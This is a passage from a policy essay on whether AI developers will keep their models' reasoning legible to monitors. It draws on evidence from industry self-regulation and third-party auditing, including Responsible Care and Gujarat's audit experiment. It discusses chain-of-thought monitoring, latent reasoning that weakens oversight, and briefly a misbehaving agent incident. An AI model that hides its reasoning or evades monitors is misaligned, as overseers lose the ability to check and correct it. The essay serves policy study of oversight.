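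The company's discounted gains before its rival follows add up to *g*(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*), and its discounted losses afterwards to *l*·*d*^*L*/(1 − *d*). The promise holds if the losses are at least as large as the gains. Both sides contain 1 − *d*, which cancels:

*g*(1 − *d*^*L*) ≤ *l*·*d*^*L*

| Quarters until the rival follows | Gain at *d* = 0.9 | Later loss at *d* = 0.9 | Gain at *d* = 0.8 | Later loss at *d* = 0.8 |
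|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 2.6 |

With *d* at 0.9, the promise holds if the rival takes up to four quarters to notice and follow, but not five. With *d* at 0.8, the limit is two quarters. A company that comes to believe the race is nearly over may therefore break a promise it would otherwise have kept, even though the tax hasn't changed.

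A penalty can make up for slow detection. If the rival takes six quarters to notice and *d* is 0.9, the gains exceed the losses by about 3.4. The penalty has to be larger, about 6.5 or $650 million, because the company discounts a penalty it won't pay for six quarters. If detection takes eight quarters, the penalty has to be nearly $2 billion. Faster detection, for example through the public disclosures that Davies and Bearman propose, would allow a much smaller penalty.

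### What the calculation leaves out

The example favors keeping the promise because it assumes that each company bears $300 million a quarter of the harm from unreadable reasoning. Much of the real harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. If each company bore only $100 million, that would cancel its saving on computing, and *l* would be zero. A company could then break the promise, profit until its rival followed, and lose nothing afterwards, so the promise would fail however quickly the rival noticed. If the companies bore even less, both would be better off once both had switched, so both would want to drop the promise and only outsiders would want them to keep it.

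There are also more than two AI companies, and they differ. If detection takes three quarters, a company with *d* = 0.8 will switch even if all the others have *d* = 0.9 and would have kept the promise. A company that has fallen behind may be the first to switch, since it has more customers to win and less business to lose. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI's rivals copying the technique and taking it further. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, already treats effective depth as a main direction for scaling its models and has finished preliminary experiments, according to the note that Yicai reported.

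A newcomer may never have made the promise. The companies that did could then abandon legible reasoning to keep up with it, even if none of them had cheated first.

Rivals can also mistake an honest change for cheating. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company chose to sacrifice monitorability or reduced it unintentionally through ordinary training improvements. Suppose rivals raise a false alarm in 5% of quarters, and any alarm ends the agreement for good. The agreement then has only a 54% chance of surviving three years, even if nobody cheats. Letting a company explain itself and return to the agreement would make the agreement less fragile, but it would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

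### Does the size of the tax decide who must act?

Delaney and colleagues argue that the size of the tax determines what kind of coordination is needed. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement between companies may be enough. If it is larger, some company will probably break it. A domestic law could then bind every competitor in the country. But if the law is expensive to follow, those companies may fall behind foreign ones, and governments may then need an international agreement.

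The invented example supports the first step of this argument. With *d* = 0.9 and *l* = 2, reducing the gain from 3 to 1 gives the rival ten quarters to notice instead of four. Increasing it to 6 leaves only two. How soon the rival notices also matters. With the gain fixed at 3, the promise holds only if the rival notices within four quarters. A government that made violations easier to detect might therefore save a voluntary agreement without regulating how companies build their models. This supports Delaney and colleagues' recommendation that governments prepare means of verification whatever the size of the tax.

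A more pessimistic view is that developers will choose performance whenever it conflicts with monitorability. For years monitorability came with better performance, so developers' record of keeping reasoning legible is weak evidence of what they will do when the two conflict. The Frontier Model Forum's "all else equal" norm applies only when preserving monitorability requires no sacrifice, and four leading developers have already retreated from their pledges to pause.

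"Whenever" is too strong, though. OpenAI pays for monitoring on all of Astra's work with tools, although it expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, when it had obvious reasons of its own to do so. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, say the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI probably gave up some efficiency, but outsiders can't check how much.

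Companies will probably accept a modest extra cost to keep the promise when a failure would hurt them too. OpenAI already seems to accept adding at least a few per cent to its computing costs. If latent reasoning let a rival do the same work for a third of the price, a purely voluntary promise would be unlikely to last.

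## See what happens to a company that breaks the rules

A large enough penalty can make breaking a promise unprofitable. The American chemical industry ran Responsible Care for its first decade with almost no penalties. Researchers can measure the results because the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected figures on each plant's toxic emissions since 1987.

### Responsible Care's first ten years

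Canadian chemical makers started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s (Gunningham 1994, *Policing Pollution*). The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output.

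Six codes set out more than 100 practices, on subjects from emergency planning to how customers handle chemicals. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required activities rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing" reductions in waste but gave no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. At first, only the consultant who added up the results saw individual companies' answers, according to *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002). The association set no deadline for putting the codes into practice until 1996, when its board chose the end of 1999. The board also began giving the names of the slowest companies to a committee, which contacted them and urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly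 resigned under this pressure. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it says it never expelled one.

King and Lenox wanted to find out whether self-regulation could work without penalties. Peer pressure might have been enough, because chief executives don't like to look bad in front of each other, and the association gave them thousands of meetings a year where that could happen. Companies could also learn from each other how to cut waste more cheaply, or come to care more about the people who lived next to their plants.

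### Did the members pollute less?

They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, they weighted each one according to the size of spill that triggers emergency rules. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's emissions with what was normal that year for a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

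Companies whose plants were dirtier than normal were more likely to be members, which is the adverse selection that the badge on the invented river would produce. Members also cut their emissions more slowly than non-members after 1990, relative to what was normal for their plants. This second result is less certain, because King and Lenox found no statistically significant difference when they looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, though few companies did either. Overall, King and Lenox found some evidence that membership slowed companies' progress and none that it helped.

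Members of the programme improved no faster after 1990 than before, while companies outside it sped up. This was easy to miss in the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions, which fell by nearly half over the period.

Comparing members with non-members can still mislead, because companies choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they pollute. Economists call this self-selection. Suppose members' emissions fall by 2% a year and everyone else's by 4%. If the members own older plants and would have managed only 1% on their own, the programme has doubled their progress, even though the comparison makes it look useless. If they had been planning to cut 3% anyway, the programme has slowed them down. A researcher can observe the 2% but not what the members would have done without the programme.

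In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to get around this problem by finding something that pushes a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant they are studying. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Using many such pushes, the economists could estimate how membership itself affected a plant's pollution. For companies with only one plant, they relied on other facts, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

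The method goes wrong if Dow learns something in New Jersey that also helps it clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that this effect was small. They found no problem in their statistical checks, but such checks can't prove the assumption right.

They first applied the method to data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, membership was associated with about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After it, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5%, small enough to be due to chance, so most of the gap came from which companies had joined. The plausible range for the main result ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

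Their final estimate, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, was less favourable to the programme. By that estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimates vary too much to be sure that the programme made pollution worse, but none suggests that it reduced pollution much.

The economists also thought some of King and Lenox's data were poor. King and Lenox had estimated plants' sizes in earlier years partly from the change in output that each plant reported. A plant whose output fell by a fifth was supposed to report 0.8, but might report 8 or 80. Reassuringly, a study that used different data on plant size and dealt better with self-selection also found no benefit.

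### What a defender of the programme can say

Only one of the programme's six codes was about pollution, and the industry had started the programme because of an accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

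This is the best evidence for the programme, but it is weaker than it looks. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only after a correction for self-selection, which implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, a reduction of 2.72. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66, less than a quarter as large. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and the effect on fatal accidents alone could be chance.

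Still, the same programme could plausibly have prevented accidents and done nothing about pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a safer plant saves its owner money on insurance and legal claims. Much of the improvement in safety comes from managers paying attention, which costs little, and an annual form that the chief executive has to sign may get them to do it. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a company that spent the money got little back.

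A defender can also argue, as King and Lenox themselves suggest, that non-members cleaned up because the programme drew attention to them, which would make members look worse by comparison. This may be true, but it is an odd defence because it implies that the programme mainly affected companies that didn't join.

The association eventually accepted some of the criticism and brought in outside certification and a system for disciplining members. In his account for the Tuck School of Business, King credits his own research with Lenox for part of that change.

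### Associations that did throw members out

Nash compared Responsible Care with other trade associations' programmes. Four of the programmes, from related industries and about the same time, differed a good deal in the penalties they allowed for members that broke the rules.

| Programme | Must members join? | Who checked, around 2000 | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Yes | The company itself, with an optional review | Pressure from other members; no expulsions |
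| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Yes | An outside firm, compulsory | Suspension and expulsion, both used |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Yes | The company itself, with an optional review | Expulsion possible |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | No; about a third did | The company itself | Pressure from other members |

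The chemical distributors, who buy from the manufacturers and deliver to users, were the strictest. Their association suspended several companies for missing its first reporting deadline in 1992, and all of them later met the requirements and returned. In 1995 it expelled three companies that wouldn't send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and it later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site inspection.

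Distributors did this because they had their own reason to want enforcement. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check on the companies that handled their products, and the makers could stop supplying a distributor that failed. Each maker audited in its own way, so a distributor might have to go through several audits. A single inspection that every supplier trusted would save distributors trouble, but suppliers would trust it only if the association expelled members who refused it. Responsible Care may therefore have worked best on companies that weren't in it. Nash describes a study of 16 chemical companies, all of which had begun to demand more of their distributors.

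All twelve of the expelled distributors had refused to be checked, which is much easier to prove than careless handling of chemicals and much harder for the member to dispute. The association kept their names secret, so the public couldn't avoid them. When Nash wrote, nobody had tested whether the distributors' programme reduced spills or pollution.

In 2003, Nash and Lenox compared four trade associations' programmes to see whether the threat of expulsion kept bad companies from signing up. Drawing on that work and on his studies with King, Lenox argued that a programme with no explicit way to punish members is likely to attract poor performers and then let them relax their efforts. The evidence for this is strongest for Responsible Care. With only four programmes to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between industries such as forestry and textiles.

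The ski industry also set up a programme without penalties. In the late 1990s the US Forest Service was revising its plans for the national forests, and environmentalists favoured a version with new limits on skiing and ski area development, as Rivera (2011) recounts in *Is greener whiter?*. In 2000 the National Ski Areas Association launched Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary environmental charter with no outside oversight, specific standards or sanctions.

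*Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) examined how ski areas in the western United States adopted the program. High Country News reported that the program had 177 member resorts, and that the study found members more likely than other resorts to score poorly on an environmental scorecard. Rivera and De Leon thought the members were hoping to look greener without doing the work.

The scores came from an environmental group, the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, and covered 2001 and 2002. Resorts complained that the scores were the wrong data and left out much of their environmental work, according to SAM Magazine (2004), a ski industry publication. The researchers replied that no other outside data existed. The complaint was fair, since a campaign group's grades reflect its own priorities. But the resorts had set up a programme that produced no independent figures, so they had little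 to offer instead. Two years is also very early to judge whether a programme has changed resorts' behaviour, so the study provides stronger evidence about which resorts joined than about the effects of joining.

In response, the association planned tiers that resorts could move up through. Auden Schendler of the Aspen Skiing Company told SAM Magazine that resorts would be "embarrassed not to be at a higher level", and chemical companies had by then relied on embarrassment for a decade.

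### Why the biggest members are safest

Lenox notes that fishermen in some New England towns cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who takes too many lobsters. Companies can't destroy each other's property, and competition law stops them from boycotting a rival together.

Even expulsion is hard to use against a large member. Executives from the member companies sit on the board that would have to vote for it, and large companies tend to start these programmes and pay for them. Gunningham describes Responsible Care as driven by the multinationals, which wanted smaller companies to behave because the public blamed the whole industry for any accident. If the association had expelled a multinational, the public would still have blamed everyone for that company's accidents, and the other members would have lost what influence they had over it.

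It is much easier to expel a small distributor that refuses an inspection. The association loses one member's dues, and everyone else's membership becomes a little more valuable.

An outsider with power over the members can get around this. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that the nuclear industry's institute did better than Responsible Care because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. The Bangladesh Accord gave trade unions a similar power.

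### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands had been paying for factory audits for years. Within weeks, brands such as H&M and Inditex signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, and more than 200 companies eventually joined. Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly North American, declined to join and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

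Both programmes ran for five years. They sent engineers to inspect factories, published lists of the repairs each factory needed, and made member brands stop buying from factories that refused to make the repairs. But under the Accord, a union could take a brand to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. The Alliance had no unions among its parties, so workers' representatives could not bring such a claim against its members.

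The Accord covered about 1,600 factories, which had finished around 85% of the repairs when its first term ended in 2018. The Alliance covered several hundred and reported 93% when it closed that year. These are the programmes' own figures, and they aren't strictly comparable, because the factories differed and a programme can raise its average by dropping its worst factories. But they make it hard to argue that arbitration got the repairs done. Factory owners in both programmes risked losing their foreign customers, which is probably why they made the repairs. The Alliance may also have worked harder because critics constantly compared it with the Accord.

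The unions used arbitration only twice, both times in 2016, against brands whose names remained confidential. They accused the brands of failing to make sure that their suppliers carried out repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for work on the factories. There may have been only two cases among 200 companies because the threat of arbitration made the rest comply, or because cases were too slow and expensive to bring often. Either way, a brand that had fallen behind had to pay, and the unions didn't need a vote from its competitors.

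### Who could make an AI developer pay

Customers are the nearest equivalent to the chemical makers who audited their distributors. A bank that lets an AI agent work in its systems has its own reasons to want a monitor that can read the agent's reasoning. It could require this in the contract and change suppliers if the reasoning became unreadable, but it would have to know which supplier was better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that self-regulation can settle into a stable state where customers can compare companies and all of them behave well, or one where customers can't tell them apart and no company gains by spending money on good behaviour. Buyers of AI are closer to the second, since developers don't test monitorability in a common way. Many customers would also take the cheaper model, particularly if an accident would mostly hurt somebody else.

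Insurers care about accidents even when customers don't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the nuclear industry's institute works closely with the industry's mutual insurer. An insurer could charge an AI developer more, or refuse to cover harm done by its agents, if nobody could read the agents' reasoning. But the insurer would need to know roughly how much risk unreadable reasoning adds, and there are few accidents to learn from. A very large developer might also go without insurance.

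Investors lose money when a company has a disaster, but they profit when it cuts costs. In the earlier example, shareholders of the company that secretly switched to latent reasoning would have had little reason to complain unless they expected an accident or a penalty.

Staff are better placed to notice a breach, since they design and train the models. They can object before the company releases anything, and they can resign, which hurts the company when experienced researchers are scarce. Some employees at these companies support the norm, including some who co-wrote the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. But employees who speak publicly may risk their jobs and break confidentiality agreements, and outsiders may never hear about an internal objection that fails.

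That leaves the other companies that made the promise. Their simplest response is to drop it too, which is the punishment in the earlier calculation. This removes the cheat's advantage but leaves the public with two unreadable models instead of one. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would be milder, since an expelled developer could keep selling its models as before. It is also probably less likely, because the Forum would be much less useful without OpenAI or Google.

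As far as the public record shows, none of these groups has yet penalized a developer for making its models' reasoning harder to read. The closest thing to a penalty has been criticism, such as safety researchers' objections to the reported use of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Criticism may have some effect on a company if many of its employees agree with the critics. But the members of Responsible Care also faced plenty of criticism, and their emissions fell no faster after 1990 than before.

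It would also be hard to say what OpenAI should be punished for, because a promise to keep reasoning "as monitorable as possible" is too vague for a customer or an arbitrator to enforce. The distributors' association could expel members for refusing an inspection because a refusal is easy to establish. An AI developer could similarly agree that refusing an outside test, or failing to report a change of architecture, counts as a breach regardless of the effect on monitorability.

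The developer could then give someone outside the industry the right to bring a claim, as the clothing brands did with the unions, but the penalties would have to be far larger. In the invented example, a company that expects to go undetected for six quarters needs to face a penalty of about $650 million. A settlement of $2.3 million is less than the company would gain from one day of breaking the promise.

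## See who checks, and who pays the checker

A penalty doesn't deter a company that expects not to be caught. Responsible Care's early members graded themselves, and critics of such programmes usually ask for third-party verification, a check by someone outside both the company and its trade association. But an outside check can be nearly worthless, and its value depends heavily on who hires the checker.

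In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) points out that both clearly violated the standard.

Audits like this have some common weaknesses. The factory often chooses and pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again next year. The factory may also know the date weeks ahead, so it can unlock the exits that morning. And the auditor may ask to see the written fire procedure without checking that the doors open.

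### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution board.

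The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. Auditors and plant owners told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

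In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a new audit system among 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to the new system for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

The new system differed in four ways. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

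Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to take readings at a sample of the plants under the old system. The plants' auditors weren't expecting this. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors had simply written down a number that would pass.

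Across the pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate the problem. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings for soot and dust still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

The experiment largely rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them than at the plants that had.

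### Did the plants clean up?

They did, on average. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only where a serious penalty was likely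 to follow.

A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant. They think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had bad records and other samples from them were also high.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes probably wouldn't work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work even if the money came from a common pool. The bonuses may have helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the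 bonuses began. But something else could have changed at the same time.

The experiment also didn't test surprise audits. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day. Only the engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits. On 23 January 2015 the pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors and re-checks of their audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the research. A notice from April 2020, reposted in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), shows the board was still assigning auditors at random.

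But independent auditors were not enough to make the system useful. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. Only six gave a total for the air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. Every auditor who measured noise did so in the daytime, although a separate limit applies at night. The board hadn't raised these gaps with the auditors, and it didn't publish the reports. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not the total, which is a fair answer to the complaint about totals but not to the others.

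The board was also understaffed. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, but the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter.

### What changes the number of violations an auditor reports

The Gujarat auditors worked in one state and measured things that an engineer could measure again. Auditors who inspect working conditions need more judgement. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 of these audits, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company did them all, mostly for Western brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, blocked fire exits or underpaid workers. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so a factory that was always dangerous couldn't distort the results.

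The average audit found 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, auditors reported 8% fewer. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, they reported 4% fewer. Teams with more auditing training found more violations, about one extra for every seven courses the best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than teams that included women.

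Auditors found only about 0.2 more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, which could be chance. Arriving unannounced can help them catch a locked door that someone would have unlocked before a scheduled visit, but it doesn't help them find lasting problems such as a missing staircase.

The effect of who pays looks much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. Duflo and colleagues had a second reading to compare with each auditor's, so they could tell when a report was false. Short and colleagues knew only how many violations each team recorded, so their study couldn't detect a violation that every team missed, such as a locked door.

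The factories that paid also had less power over their auditors than the Gujarat plants did. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. That may be why the source of the money alone had a modest effect. The brands also didn't choose at random who paid, so some of the difference may have another cause.

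*Monitoring the Monitors* (Short and colleagues, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports findings that support rotating auditors and not letting companies pay the people who audit them. Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on rotation alone. The state already made plants change auditors after three years, but each plant chose the next one.

Auditors also found fewer violations each time they returned to a factory, with nearly one fewer in the second audit than in the first, and about 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second. The factories may have been fixing their problems or learning what to hide, and a count of violations can't distinguish the two. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) say in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* that it isn't clear whether the brands' codes and monitoring can raise labour standards.

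### Certificates for good management

Many outside auditors never measure results. To meet ISO 14001, an international standard, a company must set up an environmental management system, which means it reviews how it affects the environment, makes someone responsible, and has a plan for correcting problems. An auditor can then certify that the system exists and that the company follows it. The company doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks the law less often.

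There is some evidence that this check works, even though it sounds weak. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified facilities in the United States with about 3,550 others. The average facility broke air pollution rules 11% of the time in 2000 and 2001. Certification reduced that by nearly eight percentage points, or a little under two months less time in violation over the two years.

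They suggest that companies often break rules because they don't know about them or lose track of them, and a management system is good at fixing that. Their measure of lawbreaking included the procedural requirements of a facility's permit as well as its emissions, so some of the improvement may have been in paperwork. If *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) is right that certified facilities also cut their pollution more than others, the improvement can't all have been in paperwork.

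Self-selection is a problem here too, because setting up a system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, which a careless company might not pay. Potoski and Prakash corrected for this statistically, partly by assuming that a facility's emissions affected its compliance record only by changing how likely it was to seek certification. That assumption is debatable, though they say the result doesn't depend on it. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) notes that other researchers, including King and Lenox, have been less optimistic about such systems.

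Responsible Care is a different kind of test because its members had already joined when the rules changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member had to have an outside auditor certify its system.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on members' emissions compared with plants outside the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit.

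The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of facilities reporting hazardous pollutants rose by 14%, so the average facility probably emitted less. But these figures include no comparison with companies outside the association, so they can't show whether the audits helped.

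### Why the studies disagree

The ISO 14001 studies and the Responsible Care studies measured different effects. Potoski and Prakash estimated the combined effect of the management system and the audit on companies that had volunteered for both. Vidovic and colleagues estimated what an outside auditor added for companies that already belonged to a programme and had to accept an audit. Most of the benefit might come from the management system, with the auditor adding little. The ISO studies may also not have fully corrected for the possibility that volunteers would have done better anyway.

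The contrast with Gujarat is more useful for someone designing a check. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, while Responsible Care's certified a management system. Someone other than the plants chose and paid the Gujarat auditors, and engineers repeated some of their work. The auditors' reports went to a board that could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a trade association can usually do no more than expel a member. An outside auditor with none of these advantages may not change much.

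The 2026 edition of ISO 14001 moves somewhat towards measuring results, according to Inspenet's *ISO 14001:2026 strengthens environmental management*. It is too early to know whether certified companies will do better under it.

### Five questions to ask about an auditor

The evidence suggests a short checklist that works as well for a company that tests AI models as for one that samples waste water. Outside evaluators already test some leading models, usually by agreement with the developer. The last column compares those arrangements with the ones in the Gujarat experiment.

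| Question | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | AI developers' outside evaluators | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Usually the developer | No |
| Who pays? | The plant | A common pool | Taxpayers, in the case of the UK AI Security Institute; otherwise it varies | Partly |
| What may the auditor see? | Pollution, on a date arranged in advance | The same | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Partly |
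| Who re-checks the work? | Nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody, as a routine | No |
| Who reads the report? | The pollution board, as a formality | The pollution board, with better reason to trust it | The developer, and the public if somebody publishes it | Partly |

The UK institute is the most financially independent, since the companies whose models it tests don't fund it. But an evaluator also needs access to the model, often before its release, and a developer that dislikes one report can give it less access to the next model. Even an evaluator that charges nothing can therefore face the same pressure as a Gujarat auditor who wanted to be rehired. Paying evaluators from a common pool wouldn't remove that pressure. The developer would have to give up its right to refuse access, which might happen with the auditors promised under the White House accord of September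 2026, depending on who appoints them.

Outside evaluators can already see some of the relevant evidence. The UK institute tested how much GPT-6 Astra could work out without writing anything down, and Apollo Research has staff who read models' reasoning. But tests of a finished model can't establish whether OpenAI kept its rule against grading the chain of thought. To check that, an auditor would need to see how the company calculated the model's rewards, because a written policy against grading doesn't show whether the company followed it.

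AI evaluations can also have the same weakness as announced visits. If the developer chooses when the test happens and supplies the model, the evaluator may not be testing the version that customers or the developer's own staff later use. An auditor could address this by testing the model that is in use, at a time the developer doesn't choose.

Re-checking is probably the cheapest item to add. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests, as Gujarat's engineers did. If a flattering report would bring an evaluator $200,000 in future work and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $1 million to deter it. For a small organisation, losing access to every developer's models might be enough.

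The last question is the hardest for the industry to resolve on its own. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the people who read the audits could shut the plants down. An AI developer may already know that its model's reasoning has become harder to monitor when an evaluator reports it. The finding is more likely to lead to change if it also reaches someone who can penalize the developer.

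## Decide what a checker of AI reasoning must measure

The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe into a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Nobody has set a similar standard for legible reasoning, and it is less obvious what a checker should collect. The closest equivalent to a chimney sample is the raw text a model wrote while working on a known set of tasks, along with what it then did and some independent evidence of how it reached its result. Without that evidence, a checker can judge whether the reasoning is easy to follow but not whether it reflects the process that produced the result.

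Customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, excluded Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models from a comparison because those companies gave outsiders only summaries.

A summary of a model's reasoning can be easy to read even when the reasoning itself isn't. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent. The report printed extracts of reasoning with "plain-language interpretations" beside them, presumably because readers couldn't follow the extracts. Someone who saw only the interpretations would have had no hint that the reasoning was hard to follow. A summary may also omit the one sentence a monitor needs, and some useful tests require the original because they involve rewording or deleting parts of it.

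### Five conditions for useful monitoring

For Davies and Bearman, monitoring works only if five conditions all hold. The model must need to write out its complex reasoning, people must be able to read the language it uses, and the text must reflect what the model computed. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must help it more than watching the model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures and chose at least one for each condition.

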